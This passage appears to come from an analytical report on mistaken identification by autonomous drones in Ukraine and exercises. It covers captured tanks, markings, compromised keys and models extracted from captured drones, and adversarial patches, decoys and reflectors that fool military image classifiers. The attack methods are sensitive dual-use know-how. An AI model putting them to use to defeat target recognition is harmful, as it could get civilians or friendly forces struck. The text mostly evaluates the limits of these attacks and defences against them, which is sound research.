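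Soldiers on foot are harder to tell apart. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) quotes the Washington analyst Kateryna Bondar on software trained on Ukraine's huge archive of combat footage, much of it from cheap analogue cameras. She said the software will distinguish a tank from a person, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one "has not been solved".

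The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. It has left automatic firing switched off, partly because soldiers on both sides may wear the same uniform, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. An interviewee told GZERO Media about a case in which software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the people who noticed the error took it as a reason to keep a human in control.

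### Friendly T-72s in exercise Allied Spirit 25-01

Human observers make the same mistake. Allied Spirit is a recurring exercise that the US Army runs with its allies in Germany, and the 2025 round lasted from 22 February to 24 March, according to CZ Defence's *Allied Spirit 2025 from the perspective of the 74th Mechanized Battalion* (2025). *Is That T-72 Friendly?*, by Captain Marc Melfi and Sergeant First Class Stuart David, who coach visiting units at the training centre in Hohenfels, describes what went wrong. A Lithuanian brigade commanded an American cavalry squadron, a Lithuanian infantry battalion and a Czech armoured troop. Both this friendly force and the troops playing the enemy had T-72 tanks and BMP infantry fighting vehicles, which are Soviet designs.

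Throughout the exercise, American forces misidentified the Czech T-72s as enemy vehicles. Helicopter crews and forward observers, the soldiers who find targets for artillery, "repeatedly targeted friendly armor". Melfi and David do not say how many times this happened, but they report that in Combined Resolve 25-01, another exercise at the same centre, one American brigade had more than 40 misidentification incidents. In several of them, soldiers reported friendly BTRs, which are Soviet-designed troop carriers, as hostile. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of vehicles the brigade identified.

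The soldiers assumed the Czech tanks were hostile because they were Soviet-pattern vehicles, although nobody had captured or disguised them. Melfi and David blame the soldiers' training. The Army's standard recognition test uses still, often poor-quality pictures of vehicles from the front and side. Drone operators see vehicles through a drone's camera, often as thermal images, and rarely practise identifying them that way.

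Melfi and David recommend several remedies:

- a recognition course that uses day and night drone footage
- updated profiles of the vehicles in the area before each mission
- a second person to confirm each identification before anyone fires
- pairing drone operators with forward observers.

They call the pairing a proven technique but offer no figures for how much it helps. Forward observers were among those who targeted the Czech tanks, so a second observer adds little if both believe that every T-72 is hostile. Studying turrets and hulls helps where the Czech version looks different from the enemy's, but it would not help with a captured tank of the same version.

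Software did no better at the training centre, where units that tried AI tools for vehicle identification found that the tools could tell only tracked vehicles from wheeled ones. More capable systems exist. An engineer at a Ukrainian drone company told WhoWhatWhy that the company's software could distinguish a truck, a decoy and a tank, but recognising an object's type does not establish which side is using it.

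Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which such software classifies an ally's T-72 as hostile with 89 per cent confidence because it was trained on T-72s only as enemy vehicles. Nothing in the picture would lower that confidence, since the tank really is a T-72.

### How much equipment has changed hands in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the best public count of captured equipment. Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues (2022) began a list of Russian losses on the open-source website Oryx when the full-scale invasion started, and they still update it. They include a vehicle only if they have a photograph or video of it. By 2026 the list held 23,703 Russian items, of which Ukraine had captured 2,830. A matching list by Janovsky and colleagues covers 11,683 Ukrainian items, 1,191 of them captured by Russia. Several tank models appear on both lists:

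| Tank | Russian losses | Captured by Ukraine | Ukrainian losses | Captured by Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72B | 365 | 64 | 60 | 6 |
| T-72AV | 28 | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| T-64BV | 97 | 3 | 493 | 51 |
| All tanks | 4,407 | 538 | 1,440 | 151 |

If a captured vehicle's new owner later loses it, the compilers count it only once, as a loss of the original owner. The 97 T-64BVs on the Russian list therefore came from Russia's own side, not from captured Ukrainian tanks. The two fleets overlapped before either side captured anything, and capture has mixed them further.

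The lists count losses, so they do not show how many captured tanks are in service today. Compilers mark some tanks as stripped for parts and others as captured and later destroyed. Interfax-Ukraine's *Invaders lose at least 2,000 tanks in hostilities on Ukrainian territory* repeats a May 2023 claim that all 544 Russian tanks captured by then were fighting for Ukraine, which is more than the evidence supports. The lists also omit captures that nobody photographed. They show that hundreds of tanks have changed hands, but not the local proportions that a weapon would need.

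Those proportions can change quickly. Forty days into the invasion, Oryx had documented 168 captured Russian tanks, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine captures almost 1000 Russian armored vehicles*. The total reached 544 in May 2023 and has barely risen since, so most of the captures came early. A target list written in February 2022 would have been badly out of date by April, when the front was moving fastest and friendly units were hardest to locate.

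Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians are repairing captured Ukrainian Vampire drones* (2026) describes a Russian cottage industry that has repaired these heavy bomber drones since 2024 and makes spare parts for them. Russian state media reported in May 2026 that captured drones of this kind were carrying supplies to the front in Sumy region. Because Ukraine flies the same model, a defender who recognises a repaired Vampire may assume it is friendly and let it pass.

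Other captured drones are used for parts. A Russian workshop in occupied Donetsk region takes apart damaged Ukrainian drones and builds new ones from the pieces, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russians turn captured Ukrainian drones into 'Frankenstein' weapons and send them back* (2026), which cites the Russian state news agency TASS. A Russian officer quoted by UNITED24 Media said the workshop sifts through 1,500 drones to build 300 to 400 every two weeks. Both sides have reasons to publicise the story, and nobody independent has checked the figure. A drone assembled this way may no longer resemble any Ukrainian model, so it is less relevant to mistaken identity than the repaired Vampires are.

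Even a drone's wreckage may not show who launched it. On 8 June 2026 a drone exploded near the Moldovan village of Lopatna during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Moldova's foreign ministry said it was very likely of Ukrainian origin, while Ukraine's foreign minister said it was Russian. NV's *Russia likely using captured Ukrainian drones for provocations* reports the suspicion that Russia is flying captured drones to stage incidents and blame Ukraine, and Poland's defence minister warned of the same tactic in July. This remains unproved, but if Russia did launch a captured Ukrainian drone, Moldova could have been right about who made it and Ukraine about who used it.

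### Markings and how long they stay useful

Soldiers who capture an enemy vehicle normally paint their own marking over the old one to show that it has changed sides. Russian crews, for example, marked their vehicles with large letters such as Z in 2022. A classifier can learn to recognize these markings, which at least relate to a vehicle's allegiance rather than its type.

Drones can carry markings meant to be recognised by other drones. In May 2025, seven Russian V2U drones circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk before reportedly diving at cars and people in a marketplace. Ukrainian military intelligence says the V2U can select its own targets. One of the seven had colourful patterns on its wings. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examines recovered drones, said the patterns let the drones recognise one another, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous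 drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. This is his interpretation, and Russia has not published the design.

Anyone who can see a marking can copy it, which makes it less reliable evidence that a tank is friendly, just as seized radios make a correct reply less reliable. If 95% of friendly tanks display a sign and only 1% of enemy tanks do, seeing the sign multiplies the odds that a tank is friendly by 95. Once the enemy paints it on 30% of its tanks, seeing it multiplies those odds by only about 3. The law of war restricts fighting under the enemy's markings, but a weapon cannot detect whether a crew is complying.

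Armies can regularly change the identification markings on their vehicles, as they change IFF keys. But crews have to repaint every vehicle, and a drone in the air needs an update before it can recognise the new marking. Mud and battle damage can also hide markings, so a rule that treats unmarked vehicles as hostile can misidentify friendly ones, just as a rule that treats silent aircraft as hostile can misidentify friendly aircraft.

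### Keys and accounts that still work

A captured platform may also contain live keys and network accounts. An enemy who obtains them may be able to answer IFF challenges, read friendly positions, or send reports that other systems accept as genuine.

The dangerous period starts when the platform is lost and ends when the last friendly system stops accepting its credentials. Somebody has to notice the loss, which can take time if a drone disappears behind enemy lines and might have burned, sunk or landed intact, and then decide to revoke the credentials. The revocation then has to reach every system that would accept them.

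One case shows how much these delays can vary. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on China's Hainan island. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), which draws on the official damage report and interviews with crew members, the crew threw some keys and codebooks out of the aircraft but left 16 keys aboard. The crew radioed that they had landed, so American authorities knew at once and replaced almost all the keys within 15 hours.

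A worldwide key for authenticating GPS data had 250,000 users, and notifying them all took nearly two weeks. Sharing one key among many systems is convenient, but losing it can affect all of them.

On average, the number of working sets in enemy hands equals the number lost per day multiplied by the number of days each stays useful. If an army loses two intact drones with live keys every week and takes ten days to revoke each, the enemy will hold about three working sets on average. If each drone carries only a key that expires at midnight, a captured key lasts half a day on average, and the enemy will have a working set only about one-seventh of the time. This advantage disappears if the drone also carries future keys. The EP-3E carried nearly a month's worth that it did not need for its mission.

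Revoking access takes much longer when nobody knows which users are hostile. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects many Ukrainian units and drones. According to The Insider, evidence that Russian forces were using it illegally emerged as early as 2024. They had obtained terminals through import schemes rather than capture, but the effect was similar because the network was serving working terminals held by Russian forces.

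Ukraine announced a whitelist of approved Starlink terminals on 2 February 2026, and SpaceX cut off unregistered ones three days later. OSW (2026), the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, says this helped degrade Russian communications. But some Ukrainian troops who had not registered their private terminals in time also had problems, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. They were in the same position as friendly platforms that miss a change of cryptographic key.

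### When the enemy recovers the recognition software

An enemy that captures a weapon can also study the trained model the weapon uses to choose targets. The Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026) points out that many military AI systems run partly on remote servers, so a captured platform may hold only a fraction of the system's capability. That protection is weakest for an autonomous weapon designed to work without a data link, because it has to carry its target-recognition model on board.

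Recovering such weapons is common in Ukraine. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured V2Us, found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer inside, and published the details in June 2025. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*, Ukrainian electronic warfare brought down a Russian drone with automatic final guidance in the Kherson region before it had locked onto a target, and the unit that recovered it published an analysis.

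Recovering a drone's computer does not always reveal what its software was trained to recognize. Calibre Defence noted in June 2025 that it was unclear what the V2U's developers had trained it to engage. A year later, experts examining the Zaporizhzhia drone could read its list of object types because the Russians had left the software unencrypted.

Better protection would have made that harder, but perhaps not impossible. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) showed in a laboratory that someone with unrestricted physical access to certain Jetson boards can recover a neural network's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. The attack uses the board's unintended physical emissions and does not depend on a software flaw. It took days and required prior knowledge of the network's structure, and a large network would take far more effort, but *BarraCUDA* concluded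 that moderate-sized models were well within reach of a well-resourced adversary. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which an army cannot do once the enemy has captured a drone.

An opponent who recovers a weapon's model can search for its mistakes in private. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of this kind of leakage, lists designing misleading inputs among the possible abuses. But the opponent may only need to show the model pictures of various vehicles, learn which ones the weapon ignores, and use those.

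Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is in practice. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), found that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI were infeasible, and judged that older methods of concealment were often cheaper and more effective. Part of the difficulty is how much the attacker has to know about the system, and capturing one provides much of that knowledge. The study treats full knowledge of the model as the attacker's best case, but adds that each attack is specific to one model. An attack developed from one captured drone may therefore work on every drone with the same software, but fail after an update.

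An army can replace a stolen encryption key more easily than a captured recognition model. The US Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, the official report on the Hainan landing, rated the damage to American encryption as low. Designers had assumed that the enemy would eventually capture the encryption devices, so they made secrecy depend on keys that changed daily. The aircraft's intelligence-gathering software had no such protection, and the report rated the damage to some of those capabilities as medium. A recognition model resembles that software. An army can issue a new key in hours, but it has to retrain, test and reinstall a model, and the enemy can still study the old copy to learn what the army is able to recognise.

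### Reducing the value of a captured weapon

Erasing the contents is the obvious defence, and the EP-3E crew had some time to do it. About 40 minutes passed between the collision and the landing, but the crew began destroying material only after the pilot had decided where to land, which left about 20 minutes. Only one of them had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. They tore paper by hand and stamped on laptops, and the aircraft's axe was too blunt to do much damage to equipment. The investigators concluded that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive overboard, and mainly blamed a lack of training for their failure to do so.

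Designers can make a drone erase its own data, which avoids relying on a crew that might panic or forget. Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026), a manufacturer's paper, recommends that designers assume the enemy will capture the drone, and combines encrypted storage with rapid erasure and a check at start-up that the software is genuine. Deciding when to erase is difficult. A drone that waits for a crash may lose power before it finishes erasing, but if it erases whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disable it by jamming. Encrypted storage protects the model only if the captor cannot also get the decryption key, and a drone that can start by itself has to carry that key or be able to produce it.

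Tamper-resistant hardware can destroy keys when somebody opens the casing, and it makes physical measurement harder, but a determined laboratory with several captured examples can risk ruining some of them. The hardware also adds cost and weight, which armies may accept in a large missile but which are harder to justify in a cheap, disposable drone.

Expiring credentials are the most dependable of these defences because they work even if nobody notices the loss. A drone can carry only the keys it needs for one flight. The designer could also make the drone's authority to attack expire, so that an enemy who captures it and restarts it a week later cannot use it as a weapon without first altering its software. But expiry does not change a tank's appearance or remove a recognition model that the captor has already copied.

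Updating the target list can keep drones from attacking captured tanks. If a brigade reports capturing eight T-72Bs, commanders can set drones in that area not to attack that model. In the earlier example, this would spare the eight friendly tanks but also the two enemy ones. Commanders could instead exempt only the captured tanks' known positions, but those change whenever the tanks move. Either way, the unit has to report its captures promptly, and the enemy must not learn which model is exempt.

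Small Wars Journal argues that armies should test autonomous weapons with allied, captured and repurposed vehicles before fielding them, and that testers should be able to block deployment if the software fails. It acknowledges that collecting such varied data is slow and expensive. It also recommends that commanders know in advance who may switch off a faulty system and how their units will work without it. An order to switch off can prevent the next launch, but it cannot stop a drone already flying without a data link.

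## Decoys, altered appearance and errors of image classifiers

Capturing a tank changes its crew but not its appearance. An adversary can also change what a weapon's sensors pick up by building a dummy tank, hiding a real one, or printing a pattern that looks like an odd paint job to a person but makes the software miss the vehicle underneath.

### How a recogniser produces a label and a score

Software reads a colour photograph as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A thermal image has one number per pixel, which measures the heat radiation arriving from that direction. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a detailed picture, in which man-made objects usually look bright. Engineers mostly treat that picture as a greyscale photograph, according to Zhang and colleagues, so they tend to use similar neural networks for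 all three kinds of image.

The network passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, using weights that it acquired in training. It ends with one raw score, z, for each category it knows. A standard formula called the softmax turns the raw scores into the confidence scores that a user sees:

confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

If an image classifier gives raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, its confidence in "tank" is 0.94. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 0.94, because only the gaps between the scores matter. An unfamiliar combine harvester can therefore be labelled a tank with the same confidence as a typical tank. The confidences must add up to 1, so the harvester gets a label even if it fits none of the categories.

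Detectors such as YOLO, a widely used family of fast object-finding networks, score how likely each box in the image is to contain any object, as well as how likely the object is to belong to each class. They usually discard boxes whose object score is below 0.5. This filters out some unfamiliar objects, but the same network computes both scores from the same pixels, so one deception can change both.

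Recognisers also make such errors when nobody is deceiving them. Academic models name the vehicles in a well-known public set of radar images with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but those images are already cropped and centred on the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to both find and name the same vehicles in larger scenes, and it scored 57 out of 100 on a combined measure of the two tasks. In their drone footage of a Jeep in the desert, one model often labelled the Jeep a building.

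### Decoys and camouflage

A decoy copies the signature of a real target. If a dummy rocket launcher has the right outline and gives off heat in the right place, a recogniser that labels it "launcher" is working as trained.

In a hypothetical area with 10 real launchers and 30 dummies, a drone's software might label 9 of the launchers and 24 of the dummies as launchers, so only 27 per cent of its attacks would hit a real one. A stricter test might reject 18 of those 24 dummies, but it would probably reject some launchers too, such as those with cold engines. If it rejected 2 of the 9 launchers, the drone would attack 7 launchers and 6 dummies. More than half of its attacks would hit real launchers, but 3 of the 10 launchers would escape instead of 1.

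Camouflage removes evidence of a target. Netting over a launcher, for example, makes it harder for both people and machines to find. An adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model misclassifies it, may instead leave the launcher plainly visible to people.

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) summarises American principles under which deception targets the enemy's human decision maker, and the enemy's sensors normally serve only to carry the false story. An autonomous weapon has no human decision maker behind its sensor once it is in the air, so deceivers only need to make its classifier output the label they want. NATO's principles add that the enemy should be able to verify the story through its own intelligence collection. A headquarters might notice that a decoy battery of launchers never receives ammunition, but a drone with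 one camera has nothing to check the picture against, which makes it easier to deceive.

Both armies in Ukraine use decoys, but good public measurements of their effect are scarce. Ryan and Singer observe that only a handful of the tens of thousands of open-source reports on the war's lessons have examined deception. In one operation they describe, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines. The speakers played recorded Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles, with armed drones overhead, then attacked somewhere else and took a section of trench. The attack succeeded, but the voices were aimed at human listeners, and nobody can say how much they contributed, because the Russians also faced an all-robot force coming from an unexpected direction.

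To measure how well decoys work against recognition software, researchers would need to know how many weapons struck decoys and how the software had labelled those decoys. The decoys' owner can count the strikes but has reason to exaggerate the number. Only the attacker could know the labels, and may never receive them if the drone has no data link.

### Patterns that exploit what the model has learned

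The attacker's problem has a compact mathematical form, which Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, set out for aerial images. Let x be the image, y the correct answer and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), where δ must belong to a permitted set Δ

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase it. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, which requires access to the developer's systems. The set Δ limits how the attacker can change the picture, since otherwise the attacker could replace it with another one. In early research, Δ allowed a tiny change to every pixel. For a printed patch, it allows any change inside one small area and none outside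 it.

Small changes can have large effects because a network adds up many numbers. If 10,000 pixels each shift a score by 0.001 in the direction the attacker wants, the score moves by 10, more than enough to reverse the classification in the tank example above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move the score by only about 0.1. This simplifies how a deep network works, but it explains why an optimised pattern can fool a classifier when random clutter does not.

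A physical pattern has a harder job, because the attacker cannot choose the image. The drone may approach from any side, in sun or shade, and from far enough away that the pattern covers only a few pixels. The attacker therefore has to find one δ that works on average over many views:

maximise the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over many transformations t

Each t stands for a change such as a turn, a shadow or a greater distance. The pattern also has to work after it is printed and when a sensor records it. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and a thermal camera records heat, so a design in coloured ink may not appear in its image at all.

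Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal reflectors on and around a vehicle to test whether the reflections would make a radar recogniser mislabel it. If the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be, the reflectors fooled the recogniser up to 99.2 per cent of the time. If the radar could be in any direction, the rate fell to 69.1 per cent. Randomly arranged reflectors with the same all-round coverage fooled it only 7.4 per cent of the time, so the extra reflections alone did not explain the result.

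Knowing the model also helps an attacker, but an attack can succeed without a copy of it. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures. An attacker with a complete copy, which a captured weapon might supply, cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who trained a substitute on different data and guessed the design wrongly still cut it to 18 per cent. These results suggest that secrecy alone is weak protection, but the pictures were tiny and the attacker could alter every pixel, so the figures are a poor guide to how well such attacks would work on a tank in a field.

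### Hiding, passing as friendly and making others look hostile

Hiding a target is the easiest of an attacker's aims, because the attacker only has to push the score for "tank" or "object" below the threshold, and it does not matter what the software reports instead. Most physical experiments have tested this kind of attack.

To make an enemy tank look friendly, the attacker must get the classifier to give one particular wrong label. The attacker now minimises L(f(x + δ), t), where t is that label. Many recognisers label only types of object and have no "friendly" category, so the attacker would have to settle for a harmless type such as a bus. A tank labelled "bus" is safe from a drone that attacks only objects it labels as tanks. But if the drone attacks every vehicle in an area except those it recognises as friendly, the tank is safe only if it goes undetected or gets the friendly label.

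Making an ambulance or an opponent's own tank look hostile is harder still. The attacker must again make the classifier assign one particular label, with a score high enough to trigger an attack, and must also put the pattern on a vehicle that other people own and see every day.

The closest evidence that an attacker can choose the label comes from *InfraPatch* (2026), which tested vision-language models, networks that link pictures to text, on infrared images. A single greyscale patch made the models give a label chosen by the attacker. The success rate exceeded 91 per cent for three of the model variants and reached 100 per cent for one. The patch could also make a model answer "yes" instead of "no" when asked whether an object was in the picture, and the false object appeared in written captions. *InfraPatch* tested patches in image files and did not place a printed object in front of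 a thermal camera. The results show that an attacker can choose the label in principle, but not that one could make a real ambulance look like a tank to a moving drone.

Traditional decoys reverse this order of difficulty. For more than a century, armies have built harmless objects that look hostile, such as wooden tanks. The builder owns the decoy and can place it anywhere the law of war allows. A weapon that attacks the decoy may kill people who live or work nearby, even though no civilian object looked like a target.

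A patch meant only to hide its wearer can also redirect an attack. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested patches worn by people against vision-language models that find an object from a written description and draw a box around it. The models failed in three ways: they drew no box, drew it around the patch, or drew it somewhere else. All three are misses for a surveillance camera, but a weapon that aims at the centre of the box would hit no one in the first case, would probably still hit the wearer in the second, and might hit whoever was standing there in the third.

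### The RAND field test

The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues was an early attempt to find out whether such attacks would matter in a real operation. In its near-future scenario, American forces use aerial cameras, radar and intercepted radio traffic to search for a valuable enemy vehicle. Software sorts the data and people review whatever it detects. The study covered only how the enemy might hide the vehicle and left decoys for later work.

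For the camera test, a drone filmed a Jeep driving around a remote desert property from heights of up to 400 feet. The researchers designed patches against three detection models and assumed the enemy had full knowledge of them. When they pasted the patches into image files, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patches on the real Jeep worked far less well. Some confused the models at about 100 feet, for example by making them detect one Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could not resolve the pattern.

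Surveillance aircraft fly much higher than that. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances, which rules it out for a moving vehicle. They also calculated that a patch that worked on 99 per cent of video frames would still let software detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. They acknowledged that this calculation assumes errors in successive frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames show the patch from almost the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

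In the simulated radar test, adding a reflector to each vehicle cut the recogniser's score from 57 to 32. Retraining it on pictures with reflectors raised the score to 56. Reflectors also make a vehicle more conspicuous, which could prompt someone to send a camera for a closer look.

A third test supports the study's claim that crude methods often beat sophisticated ones. Software that identified speakers from recordings was right 82 per cent of the time. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced that to 70 per cent, adding static reduced it to 56, and slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32. The comparison overstates the crude methods' advantage, because the sophisticated attack was designed to defeat transcription, not speaker identification.

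The study concluded that such attacks posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2022 for the kind of surveillance the study examined.

### Experiments since 2025

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports camera tests from somewhat greater heights than earlier tests, with three cars filmed from about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 model, and the attacker had complete knowledge of it. Printed patches cut its average confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. A car that normally scored 0.9 would drop to 0.18 at the low end of that range, too low for the detector to report, but only to about 0.67 at the high end, where the detector would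 still report it.

The table of physical results cites a 2022 paper, so the field measurements may be older than the 2026 date suggests, but the comparison with simulation is still useful. In simulation, patches on the ground around a car worked best and cut confidence by 86 per cent. Outdoors, patches on the roof generally did better, probably because they stay in the same place relative to the car when the viewpoint changes. The method with the highest success rate on image files may therefore not be the one that works best outdoors.

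Wang and colleagues also fixed printed patches to car roofs. They designed the patch against the publicly available kind of model from which the defender had started, rather than the detectors they were defending, and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the defences. A detector without further training scored 0.83 on average for unpatched cars and 0.01 for patched ones. Ordinary further training on pictures from the site raised the score for patched cars to only 0.38, so the improved detector still had much of the original's weakness.

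Thermal tests have succeeded at much shorter range. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, dressed people in clothing with cold patches and filmed them with an infrared camera. At distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres, the patches hid people from a YOLOv3 detector in 92.59 per cent of trials, with the rate falling from 100 per cent at the nearest distance to 85 per cent at the farthest. A drone diving at 20 metres per second would cover the last 8.4 metres in under half a second, so the trials provide little evidence of whether the patches would hide anyone while the drone searched from farther away. The patches' success also depended on the kind of detector. In tests on image files, a pattern made for YOLOv3 fooled one detector with a different architecture only 14 per cent of the time.

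Researchers have also tried to deceive visible-light and infrared cameras together. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports outdoor tests in which a car with a coloured patch stayed below the 0.5 detection threshold from several angles and against several backgrounds, although the patch was not designed for that detector. The effect varied with physical conditions. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) used materials that differ in both colour and how strongly they radiate heat. Their patches defeated five detectors 64 to 82 per cent of the time on paired images taken from drones, and 53.5 to 59 per cent of the time in simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes. Patches made for one detector defeated the others 36 to 63 per cent of the time.

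Attacks on radar have the least physical evidence. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. Their simulation left out some of the ways echoes bounce between vehicle and reflector, and it did not account for the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector. The attacker would also need good estimates of the radar's specifications and would have to position everything precisely, then do it again if the vehicle moved.

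Vision-language models are newer and more general than the conventional detectors they might replace, but *A Unified Evaluation Framework* found in tests that they can be just as vulnerable to patches when the attacker knows the model. The paper counted a patch as successful only if the model could still find the person when a plain grey square covered the same area, which ruled out failures caused simply by blocking the view.

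Errors caused by deceptive images can also affect how a machine moves. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a robot arm whose network turns camera images and written instructions directly into motion. A printed pattern in the camera's view cut the arm's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, over 50 trials each. The pattern faced a fixed camera at close range, and the tasks did not involve targeting. The experiment is still relevant to any weapon that uses one network for both recognition and steering, because such a design produces no separate label for a second program to check.

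### Are these mostly laboratory effects?

Such attacks may be less effective in battle than in these experiments, none of which tested a fielded weapon. The highest success rates came when the tests used image files, when the camera was a few metres away, or when the attacker knew the model. When Wang and colleagues tried their patch on image files against a smaller, newer detector of the kind that suits a drone, the detector's average confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the detection threshold. An army that wants to hide a tank can already use netting and trees, which also work against human observers.

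The argument from distance is weaker for an autonomous weapon than for the surveillance that Zhang and colleagues considered. A drone that dives into its target gets close to the pattern, unlike an aircraft watching from 25,000 feet. Many small drones also search from low altitude, where a roof-sized pattern covers many pixels. A pattern that becomes effective only in the last seconds may still be too late to save the vehicle if the tracker has already locked on, so the height at which the drone selects its target matters a great deal.

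Keeping a model secret protects it less than might be expected, at least when its developers start from public software. The roof patch that cut the further-trained detector's score to 0.38 was made using the public model that detector was built on. A cheap drone with a standard detector is likely to be easier to attack than a system a large company built from scratch.

A defender can quickly retrain the software against a pattern, but must first discover it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which cause missed detections are hard to notice because they are designed to leave no trace. Their scenario also had other sensors and analysts, whereas a drone without a data link sends back no footage when it flies past a tank carrying such a pattern, and its owners may conclude that the road was empty.

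Hiding a vehicle from a low-flying camera drone is a practical risk, since several outdoor tests have done something close to it. Hiding one from radar by the same means has worked only in simulation. Using a printed pattern to make a friendly or civilian vehicle look hostile has not been shown to work outside image files. At present, ordinary mistakes, decoys and captured tanks are more likely to cause an attack on such a vehicle.

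### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker's best efforts into the training data. The developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change:

minimise, over the model's weights, the average of [the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ]

The model gets better at resisting changes in Δ but often gets worse at recognising unaltered objects. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20 per cent on ordinary images, and a loss of 36 per cent for one object detector. If a 20 per cent loss came entirely from missed tanks, a model that used to find 90 tanks out of 100 would find 72. The method also needs many labelled images. When Wang and colleagues tried it with fewer than 1,000, training was unstable and the results were poor under every condition.

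The paper's own defence, ARMOR, requires fewer resources. During training, it blacks out the background so that the model has to rely on the vehicle, and it puts random patches on the vehicles so that the model learns to recognise them despite the patches. The table shows average confidence in tests with printed patches. The tests with motion blur used toy cars.

| Detector | No patch | Patch | Motion blur, no patch | Motion blur, patch |
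|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary further training | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

On clear pictures, the defence reduces the model's performance only slightly. On blurred ones, the defended model gave unaltered cars an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary training. Its scores varied widely, so a fair number of cars probably fell below 0.5. A fast drone with a cheap camera will produce many blurred pictures, so an army that tested this defence only on sharp ones would not discover how many targets the model was missing.

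The defence also weakens when the attacker knows about it. In tests on image files, patches designed against ARMOR reduced its confidence to 0.62, and the most effective variant reduced it to 0.48, just under the threshold.

Some defences that need fewer resources can make classifiers less accurate. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models so that an army could replace the one in use if the enemy stole it. When they split the training data among three models, each was 10 to 12 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. They also tried scrambling the pixels in a secret order, which made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 20 per cent.

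### Adding other sensors

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues expected a combination of sensors to defeat most adversarial attacks, because each attack worked on only one type of sensor. The patches that fool both visible-light and infrared cameras have since weakened that argument, though nobody has shown a single object that also deceives radar. A drone with a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar would be much harder to fool, but heavier and more expensive.

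The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the weapon combines the results. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each find 90 of 100 tanks, each mistake 5 of 100 harmless vehicles for tanks, and make their errors independently. If the weapon attacks only when both report a tank, it finds 81 of the tanks and would attack about one harmless vehicle in 400. If it attacks when either reports a tank, it finds 99 and would attack almost one harmless vehicle in 10.

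The choice of rule also changes how many sensors an enemy must deceive. As with IFF, if the rule requires two sensors to agree, an enemy can hide a tank by deceiving one of them but must deceive both to make an ambulance look like a tank. If a report from either sensor is enough, these numbers are reversed. A commander who thinks mistaking something else for an enemy is much worse than missing a tank should require agreement, and accept that more tanks will get away.

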